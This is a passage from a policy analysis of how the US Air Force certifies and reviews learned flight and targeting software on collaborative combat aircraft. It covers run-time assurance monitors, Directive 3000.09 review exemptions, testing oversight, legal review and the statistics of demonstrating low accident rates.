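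The system's designers ranked their requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions. They put avoiding interference ahead of preventing collisions because pilots could switch the system off. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots do so, leaving them with no protection. To find out how late the system could safely wait, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive at the ground and pull out when they felt they had to. The results led to a rule that Auto GCAS should act only with less than 1.5 seconds left, by which time an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

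A CCA has no pilot to disturb, so its designers could let a monitor act earlier. But several of the F-16 system's rules assume that a competent pilot is flying whenever the system is not. The system does not intervene during landing or aerial refuelling, at very low speed, or when a component it relies on has failed. On a CCA, each of these exclusions would leave the learned software unguarded unless the designers added other protection.

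### The industry standard

The standards body ASTM International published the first standard for this approach, F3269, in 2017 and revised it in 2021. It is meant for uncrewed aircraft with functions too complex to certify in the usual way. *ASTM F3269*, a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, explains the draft of the second edition, which they helped write. Their group included engineers from Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration.

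The draft adds an input manager to the basic design, which checks incoming data before the monitor uses it. For every condition in which the untrusted function may operate, the draft also requires a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery that can keep the aircraft safe. Where either is missing, the designers must supply it or forbid the function to operate there. For example, if a CCA's monitor could track only friendly aircraft that broadcast their positions, the learned software could fly near those aircraft, but engineers would have to keep it away from all other aircraft or give the monitor better sensors.

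One stated goal of the revision is to let engineers upgrade the untrusted function after the aircraft's initial certification while changing the certification as little as possible. The Air Force's July press release claimed something close to this for its two architecture standards. But under F3269, such upgrades depend on an adequate monitor and recovery function, which an interface standard such as A-GRA doesn't provide by itself.

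The safety components must meet the assurance level that the untrusted function would otherwise have needed. Civil aviation grades assurance levels from A, the most rigorous, to E. If holding formation needs level A, the monitor, switch and recovery controller must all reach level A, but the learned part can meet a lower level. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) gives a typical split, with the monitor at level A and the complex function at level C. Engineers must still do the most demanding assurance work, but they do it on software that is small and conventional enough to analyse.

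The military's criticality table gives less credit for a monitor, since adding one doesn't move collision-critical software out of the most demanding class. The Air Force could still adopt F3269 as a method of proof in a CCA's certification basis, but it would have to reconcile the standard with the table. Hobbs and Li thought run-time assurance was the most likely near-term route to certifying advanced controllers, at least until engineers learn to prove how neural networks behave.

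Two of the draft's examples suggest how hard it is to provide a final fallback without a crew. In the FAA's example, a run-time assurance system monitors a machine-learning autopilot, and a pilot can disconnect both. The German Aerospace Center's example is an uncrewed cargo aircraft. If it crosses its boundary, the monitor ends the flight before it can reach a populated area. Ending the flight is reasonable for a cheap aircraft over empty fields, but it would be a last resort for a CCA flying beside a crewed fighter, possibly with weapons aboard.

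### Where the monitor can fail

A monitor can't avoid an aircraft that it hasn't detected. Auto GCAS has a stored map, but a traffic monitor needs live information, and an enemy will not broadcast its position as the X-62A's opponent did. If the monitor and the mission software share one picture of the surrounding traffic, the monitor will approve a turn straight into an aircraft missing from that picture. Position errors also require tighter limits on the aircraft's maneuvers. In the worked example, if the true gap could be 100 feet smaller than the measured one, the closing speed allowed at a measured 300 feet drops from 42 knots to 28.

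The monitor's model of the aircraft also has to be right. The mathematical guarantee applies to the model, and Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee fails if the real aircraft differs too much from it. The YFQ-42A that crashed in April had the wrong weight and balance data in its autopilot. Suppose a CCA is 20 per cent heavier than in its monitor's model, and its wings are already producing all the lift they can. The 3 g recovery becomes a 2.5 g one and opens about 417 feet instead of 500. A modest error like that might use up only some of the buffer, but the designer has to know roughly how big the error can get to allow for it.

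Someone also has to choose the right limits. Fenn and colleagues warn that simple range checks may not be enough to show whether a learned function's output is safe in context. A monitor may be the wrong choice for some tasks, since the tutorial advises against run-time assurance where a simple controller would meet the requirements. Staying inside a boundary may be one such task. Maj. Search thought an ordinary autopilot could have handled the task in which the agent made its wrong turn. If so, a programme might do better to remove boundary-keeping from the learned software.

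Recovery manoeuvres can be dangerous too, especially in formation. The hard turn in the worked example moves the CCA 500 feet sideways in about three seconds. If a second CCA is flying alongside, 500 feet away on that side, the turn takes the first into the second's position. Two CCAs may also turn towards each other when both turn away from a fighter.

The tutorial describes a similar conflict between limits. An aircraft that is about to both hit the ground and cross a boundary may not be able to avoid both. One experimental design deals with the most urgent danger first and then the next, as a human pilot would, which might mean saving the aircraft by flying it out of its airspace. A single system that accounts for all the limits together can find better escapes, such as avoiding another jet without diving into a hill, but it takes longer to build and costs more.

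All this complicates the monitor, which weakens the reason for having one. Hobbs and colleagues ask "who checks the checker?" and answer that simple switching logic and preplanned recoveries keep the job manageable. Engineers can also verify each component separately, then prove that they work together. This approach is realistic for a monitor with a map and one manoeuvre. A traffic monitor for air combat would have to track several aircraft, predict their movements and coordinate its escape with theirs. It would then do much of the same work as the tactical software, and engineers would have to certify it to a higher standard.

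The most important weakness in the Air Force's claim is that even a well-designed monitor that never changes will miss some collisions, so the accident rate depends partly on how often the policy gets into danger. Suppose a monitor prevents 98 per cent of the collisions that a policy would otherwise cause. (Test pilots knew Auto GCAS as 98 per cent reliable, according to the tutorial, though a traffic monitor could do better or worse.) If the policy would otherwise cause a collision once every 1,000 flying hours, the aircraft will have one about once every 50,000 hours. If a vendor then retrains the policy so that it wins more fights but gets into such danger once every 100 hours, the aircraft will have a collision about once every 5,000 hours, even though the certified layer hasn't changed.

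To get below one collision in a million hours, where the Air Force's scale drops from Serious to Medium, the policy on its own would have to get into danger less than once every 20,000 hours. That target is 50 times looser than it would be without run-time assurance, but every new version of the policy still has to meet it.

A programme could check this fairly easily. The tutorial suggests comparing safety layers by measuring the share of time a recovery is in control. A vendor could use the same measure to compare policies, by flying each new version through thousands of simulated sorties and holding back any that set off the monitor more often than the last. This testing would take much less work than analysing the network, but it would amount to reviewing the mission software's behaviour before each update, the step critics fear the Air Force will skip.

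### The flight record

The X-62A tests put something like run-time assurance around learned tactics. DefenseScoop reported that the project made 21 flights from December 2022 to September 2023, when the X-62A first fought a crewed F-16. The team began with defensive manoeuvres to build up safety, according to Edwards Air Force Base. On average, the team changed nearly 5,000 lines of flight-critical software for each flight.

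An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said the team could fly an agent, update it and fly it again within hours, without running into airworthiness or safety problems. The team could work that fast largely because of the "safety trip" system, which hands control back to the safety pilots. This is the best practical support for the Air Force's position, because learned software changed quickly on a real fighter and a trusted layer made that acceptable.

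But the recovery controller in that layer was a person, and a CCA has no one aboard. Nagarajan and colleagues describe the safety pilot as a "catch-all recovery function" and say that most test programmes for autonomous vehicles rely on one. A pilot can respond to dangers that nobody anticipated when writing the trips. The number of flights also doesn't show how often the trips activated or the pilots intervened. Without that count, a reviewer can't tell whether the agents flew safely or the safeguards were catching their mistakes.

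Testing has continued in the more than three years since those dogfights. The Air Force began upgrading the X-62A's sensors and mission systems in late 2025. Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA begins upgrade program, expanding boundaries in flight testing*, describes the project as preparation for more complex combat tests. In April 2026 the upgraded jet flew the infrared intercepts and, in a parallel programme called HAVE HOLIDAYS, tested safety rules that keep AI agents within user-set limits, according to D'Urso (2026), in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*. HAVE HOLIDAYS is more relevant to containment than the intercepts because it tested the restraints as well as the agents.

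In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent had flown an ordinary F-16 fitted with an autonomy kit. The kit operates the flight controls and sensors without changing the jet's core software, which suggests that engineers can add learned control to a certified aircraft without altering the certified part. A pilot again sits in the cockpit, with a switch to take back control. The programme plans to move from single aircraft to several over the next one to two years, according to Shephard's *US pushes AI-controlled F-16s towards multi-aircraft autonomous combat*. Those flights should provide more evidence about collisions.

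The XQ-58A tests in Florida come closest to testing a CCA, because the jet has no cockpit. Eglin Air Force Base flies two XQ-58As as CCA stand-ins. Aerospace America (2026) reports that the test team began with basic navigation and safety checks, then moved to one-against-one intercepts beyond visual range, using agents that ranged from scripted rules to deep reinforcement learning. Most recently, an F-15E and an F-16 worked with two XQ-58As in a two-against-two scenario.

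It is unclear how much these flights show about containment. Opponents beyond visual range are miles apart, so a collision monitor would rarely have needed to intervene between them. The latest test was meant mainly to measure how well a pilot copes with directing autonomous wingmen. Maj. Trent McMullen, one of the test squadron's leaders, said that creating the agents had been easier than integrating them with old hardware, data links and requirements not written with autonomy in mind.

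People who run such tests still consider the safety question open. Andrew van Timmeren, a senior director at Anduril, told an AIAA panel before 2026 that for nearly all uncrewed aircraft, and especially for the air combat demonstrations in the X-62A's programme, "airworthiness risk is assessed as high". According to Aerospace America, he doubted that the rating would fall until the military adapted its airworthiness process or wrote new criteria. The rating may reflect missing criteria and incomplete analysis as much as observed danger. He spoke before the Air Force cleared the CCAs for production, and assessors may have rated those aircraft differently since.

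Van Timmeren proposed a form of run-time assurance in which the interface to the vehicle's autonomy could filter out any suggestion that would put the aircraft in an unsafe state. Anduril, which makes the YFQ-44A, could install such a filter. The panel's report says that filtering might make the system safer but less deterministic. Van Timmeren said that many testers were already "very uncomfortable" with how these aircraft depart from normal practice.

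## If airworthiness review does not judge targeting, who does?

Testers and lawyers examine how an armed CCA finds and attacks targets, and weapon safety engineers examine how it carries and releases its missiles. Senior Pentagon officials must also approve most weapons that select their own targets, but the aircraft is exempt from that approval if a human selects each target. None of the other reviews appears to end in a certificate that the aircraft's learned software can tell friend from enemy.

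### A wrong target from an airworthy jet

Suppose a CCA is patrolling its assigned airspace when its radar picks up a friendly jet whose identification transponder has failed. The mission software labels the jet hostile and recommends an attack. An F-22 pilot approves, the missile leaves the rail cleanly and destroys the friendly jet, and the CCA flies home and lands. The CCA has attained, sustained and ended flight safely within its approved limits, so the sortie does not make it less airworthy.

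Airworthiness review would cover a collision with the friendly jet, but here the missile worked as designed and killed that jet's pilot. The same distinction applies to crewed fighters. If a pilot shoots at the wrong aircraft, investigators have good reason to examine training and identification procedures, but little reason to question whether the fighter was fit to fly.

Human approval may not catch the mistake. In 2003, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, with humans in the loop both times. In CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), Paul Scharre writes that the operators did not understand what the system was doing, partly because of automation. After the second incident, the military effectively took Patriot offline for the rest of the invasion of Iraq.

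Even a fairly accurate classifier can produce many bad recommendations when most nearby aircraft are friendly. Suppose 150 friendly aircraft and 10 hostile ones are in the area, and the software correctly labels 95 per cent of the hostile aircraft but mislabels 2 per cent of the friendly ones as hostile. On average, it will recommend 12 or 13 targets, three of them friendly. Transponders and other checks would remove many of these errors in practice, but the pilot would still depend heavily on the software's labels, especially for aircraft too far away to see.

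### Which weapons need senior approval?

The main policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

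Most autonomous weapons need approval twice. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, together with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve the weapon before formal development. The same officials must approve it again before fielding, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. They must verify, among other things, that the weapon's design and planned use account for risks to non-targets. The directive gives target selection logic as an example of what they should consider, so this review comes closest to what the critics want.

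A semi-autonomous weapon does not need the senior review if it is not intended to operate as an autonomous weapon in any of its modes. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes the review as required for semi-autonomous systems too, but the directive's text explicitly exempts them.

A CCA whose pilot selects every target therefore doesn't need senior review. The rule depends more on who selects the target than on who authorises the weapon's release. Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon's software may find and identify potential targets, suggest them to the operator, rank those the operator selects and decide when to fire. Learned software could do all of this without triggering the review, as long as the operator decides which aircraft to attack.

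A CCA would generally need senior review if it had a backup mode meant to choose new targets after losing contact with the pilot, even if crews expected to use that mode rarely. Some defensive weapons are exempt. A CCA that shot down a missile heading for a crewed fighter might qualify, even if it chose the missile as its target, as long as an operator could intervene.

Broad orders can also turn a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one. Under the directive, a particular flight of enemy aircraft counts as a specific target group, but a general type of aircraft does not. A pilot could tell a CCA to attack the four jets on the screen, but an order to attack any enemy fighter in the area would leave the selection to the software.

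Even the four jets may be a problem if they separate. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives a similar example, in which a brigade launches drones at a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. Fighters scatter much faster. Two jets flying in opposite directions at 480 knots are 80 nautical miles apart after five minutes. If the CCA has lost sight of them, its software has to determine which of the aircraft now in view were in the original group, and that comes close to selecting a target.

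Because the exemption depends on intended use, the Pentagon could classify the same aircraft as exempt or non-exempt. Just Security points to Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out an entire attack on their own, although the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision. Commanders need approval to modify or use an exempt weapon in a way that goes beyond its exemption. This rule restricts people's conduct, but the software may already be capable of more than they are allowed to use.

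Unarmed aircraft fall outside the directive. A CCA might carry only sensors, find a target and pass it to an F-22, which fires. The directive covers the fighter's guided missile, but it is less clear whether the directive also covers the CCA software that identified the target. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes to close this kind of gap by treating software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right.

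### Who decides that a CCA is exempt?

The directive calls for any finding that a weapon doesn't need senior review to be recorded in writing before formal development and again before fielding. A working group that includes members from the policy, testing and legal offices can advise on whether a weapon needs review, but only if the service asks. The Air Force could therefore decide, without consulting the group, that a CCA is exempt.

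Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use. The definition excludes tests, exercises and experiments, so Emerald Flag does not count as fielding, and the second decision may not have happened yet. The first should already have happened, since both aircraft are in production.

Outsiders have little chance of learning what the Air Force decided. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the senior review (Breaking Defense, 2023). DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the Pentagon later refused to discuss the review of any particular weapon. The Pentagon was still saying little about these reviews this June.

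The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Congress now requires the Pentagon to report such waivers, under a provision titled *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*. The provision does not require the Pentagon to report a finding that a CCA is exempt, because such a finding is not a waiver.

An approved autonomous weapon needs a new review if a software update changes its algorithms so substantially that they fall outside what the officials approved. The same applies to new missions, targets, operating environments or expected countermeasures. The directive doesn't define "substantially", so it is unclear whether retraining a network would qualify. An exempt CCA has no senior approval to reopen, so an update would trigger a review only if it took the aircraft outside the exemption, for example by adding a mode in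 which the aircraft selects its own targets.

These rules may soon change. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no new version appears to have come out by early December. Senator Ruben Gallego had questioned whether 90 days was enough time to analyse the risks and asked how the revision would prevent friendly fire, including incidents involving semi-autonomous weapons and targeting recommendations (Gallego, 2026). An answer would be directly relevant to CCAs, because a system whose software recommends targets can still count as semi-autonomous under the current directive.

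### Weapon safety

The airworthiness handbook's armaments criteria deal with accidents such as a missile hitting the wing as it leaves or launching without a command. The Air Force's safety board for non-nuclear munitions considers whether the weapons are safe to handle and use. A missile can satisfy both the criteria and the board and still hit a friendly aircraft that someone has wrongly selected as a target.

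Weapon safety engineers should reassess an update that changes the release sequence. They would have less reason to reassess one that changes only which radar contacts the software labels hostile, because the missile would still leave the aircraft in the same way.

MIL-STD-882E, the hazard standard used to give the formation-keeping software an index of 1, could also cover targeting. Directive 3000.09 requires designers to apply the standard to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons in proportion to the possible consequences of an unintended engagement, meaning an attack on a person or object that commanders did not intend to target. A system safety team could therefore list "CCA attacks a friendly aircraft" as a catastrophic hazard and trace the software that contributes to it.

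The pilot's approval would reduce the analysis required. Software that only informs an operator's decision gets an index of 3 for a catastrophic hazard, which still requires in-depth safety testing but not analysis of the software's detailed design and code. Reducing the analysis is reasonable if the pilot has another way to check the target. If the pilot sees only a symbol that the software has already marked as hostile, approval provides much less protection than the index is based on. The same approval would then have exempted the software from both the senior review and part of the safety analysis.

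### What testers examine

Testing is the review most likely to expose poor target identification. Developmental testers check whether a weapon meets its design requirements, and operational testers check whether it works for military crews in realistic conditions. Directive 3000.09 requires both kinds of testing for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including tests against enemies who adapt and an analysis of unexpected emergent behaviour. This applies however the Pentagon buys the weapon, so a CCA that is exempt from senior review must still be tested.

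For a CCA, testers could fly decoys and friendly aircraft with failed transponders past its sensors and count how often it misidentifies them. They could also test how the software ranks several real targets, since correct identification helps little if the most dangerous enemy is ranked last.

Positioning needs testing too, because it affects how long the pilot has to decide. Suppose a CCA and its target are closing at 1,000 knots, and the pilot must approve the shot before they are 20 nautical miles apart. If the software presents the target at 30 miles, the pilot has 36 seconds. A retrained policy might manoeuvre longer for a better radar view and present the target at 23 miles, which leaves 11 seconds. The identification might be more accurate, but the pilot would have less time to question it. The directive requires weapons to let operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment",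 so testers have grounds to examine this tradeoff, but it sets no minimum decision time or maximum error rate.

The directive requires further tests when software changes after initial operational testing. Testers must confirm that an update has not degraded critical safety features, using simulation and other automated tools where feasible. Testing must also show that the autonomy software can be reprogrammed rapidly. The Air Force's wish for quick updates is therefore consistent with the directive, as long as testing keeps pace with the updates.

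The amount of retesting an update needs depends partly on how it affects the software's "operating states". A CCA's targeting software might have separate states for searching, tracking, recommending a target and attacking after approval. A table called the state transition matrix records how the system can move between them. If an update let the software go straight from tracking to attacking, the matrix would change, and testers might have to repeat operational testing of the whole weapon.

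Retraining can change which aircraft the software labels hostile without changing the matrix. Suppose a new version of the classifier in the earlier example identifies 99 per cent of hostile aircraft but mislabels 4 per cent of friendly ones. It now recommends about 16 targets, six of them friendly, but the states and the permitted moves between them are the same. The Congressional Research Service gives machine learning as an example of a change to an operating state that would require new tests, but the directive doesn't make clear whether different weights in the same network count as a revised state.

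A broader clause would probably cover this case. It requires the Air Force to monitor for changes that call for more testing to prevent unintended engagements. This monitoring works only if someone compares the old and new error rates, which a vendor could do overnight in simulation. The comparison would be less reliable for enemy decoys that the simulator doesn't model well.

### Who checks the testers?

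The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is the main outside check on the services' testing. The director approves operational test plans for major programmes and any others designated for oversight, and evaluates whether autonomous weapons under that oversight have met the testing standards. The director also decides when the directive's additional tests for new or revised operating states apply.

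In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the director's office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. It had 94 staff before, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). Hegseth said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the fielding of weapons. Former senior defence officials said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* that the cut could speed up fielding but risked removing critical independent oversight.

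*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined the effects of the cuts. A letter from members of the armed services committees, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), quotes its main figures. Authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30 and programmes under oversight fell from 265 to 173, so the number of programmes per authorised civilian post rose from about two to nearly six. (The 126 posts exceed Military Times' headcount, probably because some were vacant.) GAO concluded that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity to oversee testing. Staff reported that managers had given them more programmes, some in fields they didn't know well.

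The office covers especially few of the faster acquisition programmes. Of roughly 110 programmes on the "middle tier" route, which lets the services skip some of the usual steps, only 15 were on the oversight list in February 2026, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The letter from Congress does not show whether the CCA programme is among the 173. By the end of July, the Pentagon had taken the office's unclassified annual reports off its website, which makes it harder for outsiders to follow how weapons perform in testing.

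The Air Force must still test CCAs despite the cuts, and nobody has publicly linked the cuts to a missed defect in one. But they probably leave fewer people outside the service able to judge whether its tests were hard enough. That matters more for software that changes often, because the service may decide with each new version that a light test is enough.

A draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June would write the directive's review process into law, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). It would also require systems to record target selection data and logic, and create a repository of failures and near misses. The test office would also have to ensure that these weapons work as expected against adaptive enemies. The Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

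### Legal review

Lawyers examine whether a weapon is consistent with domestic and international law, especially the law of war. Directive 3000.09 makes the head of each service responsible for ensuring that this legal review happens before the service buys or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. An armed CCA needs the review even if a human selects all its targets.

Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a legal review of new weapons. The United States has not joined the protocol but conducts an equivalent review. Lawyers reviewing a CCA would want to know whether its software allows the force to distinguish military targets from civilians and to call off an attack when doubts arise. They depend on testers for most of the evidence. Even if they find that the aircraft can be used lawfully, it could still make mistakes, and some of these, such as attacking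 a friendly fighter, might break no law.

In the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* (2026), Gerald Mako applies this process to CCA software. Mako thinks A-GRA could help reviewers because it produces comparable simulation and flight records from different vendors. One example is Sidekick's four-hour flight on the YFQ-42A in February, during which a ground operator gave high-level commands and kept supervisory control. Such records are useful, but one supervised flight provides little evidence about how the software would identify aircraft in combat.

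Mako also describes obstacles that A-GRA does not remove. Proprietary algorithms limit what government reviewers can inspect, jamming can disrupt the combined sensor picture, and frequent updates make it hard to keep the records current. Traditional legal reviews dealt with weapons whose software changed little once in service, but a lawyer who approved one version of Hivemind might have little basis for judging the version flown months later.

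The directive calls for legal review of a "modification" but does not define the word, so it is unclear whether every retrained network counts. In the Lieber Institute's *Clarity and Consequence* (2025), Davit Khachatryan proposes tying reviews to software versions. New training data, firmware changes or unexpected behaviour in the field would trigger a new review, and each major update would need an operational test before deployment. That would settle the uncertainty, but a full legal review of every overnight update would be impractical. Lawyers might instead approve a range of behaviour in advance and review a new version only if tests showed it behaving outside that range.

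Khachatryan also sees a benefit in CCAs, which could give the pilot more information and more time to check a target by flying ahead and drawing enemy fire. But a pilot who has come to trust the aircraft may approve its recommendations too readily. Testers therefore need to measure, with real crews, whether CCAs make mistaken attacks more or less common.

### How much of the gap remains?

At least under the rules as written, targeting software gets some scrutiny even though airworthiness engineers don't examine it. Learned identification, ranking and positioning on an armed CCA should all go through testing, and lawyers have to review the weapon that includes them. Whoever decides to field the aircraft will presumably see the results.

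The critics are right that when a human selects the targets, the directive doesn't require any senior official to decide whether the learned software that recommends them is good enough. None of the reviews has a published limit on the software's error rate. Retraining may change what the software recommends, and it is unclear whether that would require anything more than a check that safety features still work. The directive's testing requirements may not even apply to an unarmed CCA that finds targets for other aircraft.

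This gap would be fairly small if pilots could check each recommendation independently. It grows as the software does more of the identification and the pilot has less time, which is also when the software could help the Air Force most.

The table shows what each review examines for an armed CCA under the current rules. All but one of the functions are listed on the assumption that a human selects the targets.

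| Function | Airworthiness | Weapon safety | Testing | Senior review | Legal review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding formation near a crewed fighter | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Identifying and ranking targets | No | Only if listed as a hazard | Yes | No | Yes, as part of the weapon |
| Positioning before approval | Flight hazards only | No | Yes | No | Only as it affects human judgement |
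| Releasing a weapon after approval | Safe carriage and release | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Selecting and attacking targets alone | No | Release and listed hazards | Yes | Yes, with some defensive exceptions | Yes |
| *Does retraining reopen the review?* | *If related to airworthiness* | *If it affects release or a listed hazard* | *Yes, but the depth varies* | *If it adds autonomous targeting or exceeds an earlier approval* | *If it counts as a modification* |

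## What would it mean to certify learned tactics?

The best defence of the Air Force's division is that airworthiness engineers have never certified a fighter pilot's judgement. The reviewers who cleared the F-16 did not examine whether its pilots would choose sensible intercepts or stay out of a wingman's way. The Air Force leaves that to instructors and examiners, who run a separate system of training and check flights. If mission autonomy is "essentially the pilot in the seat", as Lt. Col. Jensen puts it, critics are wrong to want airworthiness engineers to judge its tactics.

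The defence works only if somebody examines the software as instructors examine pilots. The Air Force does not appear to have published an equivalent of pilot qualification for Hivemind or Sidekick. The comparison with pilots is therefore an argument for creating one, and the hard part is deciding what it would test and how to keep it current when the software can change overnight.

### How far is the software like a pilot?

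Jensen's unit treats the software like a student pilot and hopes to develop a "transferable capability" as good as a highly proficient fighter pilot. Brig. Gen. David Epperson, who commands the Air Force Warfare Center, expects trust to come from repetition, or "sets and reps", according to the Air & Space Forces Association transcript.

Software is in some ways easier to examine than a person. An examiner might watch a pilot on a handful of check flights, but can put a frozen policy through a million simulated ones. The policy doesn't get tired or pass out in a 9 g turn. Jensen pointed out that it also needs no proficiency training, because its skills don't fade between flights. It therefore wouldn't have to requalify after a long break, as a pilot does, but it would have to whenever someone changed it.

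A check flight covers very few of the situations a pilot may face, and it works because the examiner already knows a lot about what people can do. Browne and colleagues observe that society trusts some 16-year-olds to drive on city streets. The driving test can be short because the examiner assumes a teenager will recognise a lorry. Software may lack abilities that nobody would think to test in a person. Browne and colleagues cite a fatal crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot neither braked nor steered, although the trailer ahead had been in plain view for five seconds.

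The difficulty of a task also differs between people and software. Search writes that a pilot with 20 years of close air support in the F-16 might struggle to switch to the B-2 bomber, but that an agent has no notion of either mission and only turns inputs into outputs. The agent that made the wrong turn in his test flight was performing a task he considered easy. Software could therefore pass a syllabus ordered by human difficulty and still fail at something basic.

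A pilot also has a life to lose. Pilots who realise that they don't understand a situation can look for more information and reduce their risk, which Browne and colleagues consider a distinctly human strength. A learned policy has only the penalties that engineers put into its reward. A large penalty for collisions can partly replace fear, but only for dangers that the simulator contains. But the Air Force wants CCAs partly because it can send them where it would hesitate to send a person.

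The comparison with pilots is weakest on copying, because every aircraft runs the same software. If each of 150 pilots has a 1 per cent chance of having picked up some dangerous habit, on average one or two of them will have it, and the rest of the force can carry on. If a software version has the same chance of a dangerous flaw, the average number of affected aircraft is the same, but there is a 1 per cent chance that all 150 will have it. Copying also has a benefit, since one correction repairs every aircraft, while an instructor who corrects one pilot does not correct the others.

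Buying from several vendors would limit the damage from a shared flaw. The AIAA task force also recommends research into voting architectures, in which several systems analyse the data independently and the aircraft combines their outputs. Voting would help most if the systems were trained differently, because copies of one network would tend to make the same mistake.

### How many clean flight hours are enough?

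Flight hours seem like the natural way to qualify a pilot that nobody can question. Suppose accidents happen at random at an average rate of λ per hour. The chance of flying *T* hours without one is

e^(−λ*T*).

To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below λ, engineers need a clean record so long that an aircraft with rate λ would have had only a 5 per cent chance of achieving it. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives

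*T* ≈ 3 / λ.

The table applies this to a fleet of 150 jets that each fly 200 hours a year, or 30,000 hours in total.

| Accident rate to rule out, per hour | Clean hours needed | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 5 weeks |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10 years |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 100 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 100,000 years |

The Air Force's scale for catastrophic risks drops from Serious to Medium at one in a million. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) gives the usual civil target for catastrophic failures as one in a billion. A single accident during testing raises the amount of testing required from about 3/λ to 4.7/λ, where λ is the target rate.

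No human pilot could pass this test. By the same arithmetic, a fighter pilot with 600 accident-free hours has shown only that their accident rate is below one per 200 hours, which would be a terrible rate for any air force. Examiners pass such pilots anyway because they can rely on the record of thousands of earlier pilots who went through the same training. A new software version has no such record, except to the extent that it resembles the previous version.

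Each update therefore puts the earlier evidence in doubt. If a retrained network's flight hours have to be counted from zero and the vendor replaces it every month, the fleet flies only 2,500 hours on each version. Even with no accidents, that rules out only accident rates above about one in 830 hours. With a new version every night, the fleet flies about 82 hours on each, which rules out only rates above about one in 27 hours. Epperson expects mission autonomy to "change quite a bit" before fielding, so many of the sets and reps will have been on versions that no longer fly.

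Starting from zero is too harsh for an update that leaves most of the software unchanged. Reviewers might instead judge the process that produces the updates. Suppose a bad version causes an accident every 1,000 hours while it is in use. To keep the average across all versions below one accident per million hours, no more than one update in 1,000 can be bad. Showing this would take about 3,000 updates in a row without a bad one, or eight years of nightly releases.

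A monitor that caught 98 per cent of collisions would loosen the target to one dangerous situation in 20,000 hours, which the fleet could demonstrate in two years. A two-year demonstration is plausible for software that rarely changes, but not for software that changes every week.

Simulation is faster. With 3,750 computers, each running at 100 times real speed, a vendor could fly three million hours in an eight-hour night. Durand and colleagues describe a more efficient approach. Their program concentrates its tests where the model is most likely to fail, then uses the results to estimate the overall probability of failure. They demonstrated it on software that uses a camera to land an aircraft. The method requires a list of the conditions the software will encounter and how often each will occur. Engineers can estimate how often a runway will be wet, but in combat, an enemy who finds a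 condition that makes the software fail will create it as often as possible.

People's trust also grows faster than the evidence. Col. Helfrich said that pilots in the simulator at first wanted to control every detail of the CCA's behavior, but were content to give it broad orders after watching it perform a task hundreds of times. Even after 300 clean runs, the true failure rate could still be one in 100. That may be acceptable for choosing a search pattern, but it is much too high for joining a crewed fighter.

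### Certifying the software in full

The most demanding remedy would hold mission software to the standard for flight-control code. A trained network defeats the usual check of traceability, and reviewers also can't learn much from its test coverage, the share of a program that its tests have exercised. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons in a network to some degree, so a single test case can achieve 100 per cent coverage.

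Engineers in civil aviation have developed a substitute called learning assurance. Reviewers examine how engineers chose the training data, how they trained the model and how well it performs on data not used in training. *Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products*, by De Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart, describes a hypothetical military example from Airbus. A neural network has to find the receiving aircraft in camera images during aerial refuelling. The requirements limit it to F-15s and F-16s, in clear or cloudy skies, over sea or desert. In most of the datasets, 30 per cent of the images must show only F-15s, 30 per cent only F-16s, 30 per cent both and 10 per cent neither. Real images did not cover all these conditions, so the engineers also needed synthetic ones.

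This works because every image has a right answer that a person can check. Nobody can label the right turn in an intercept that way, because the right turn depends on what the opponent does next. The list of conditions is also much harder to write for a fight than for refuelling. De Cacqueray and colleagues think future military standards may have to address combat robustness and mission criticality, which the civil work does not cover.

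### Do the civil standards reach tactics?

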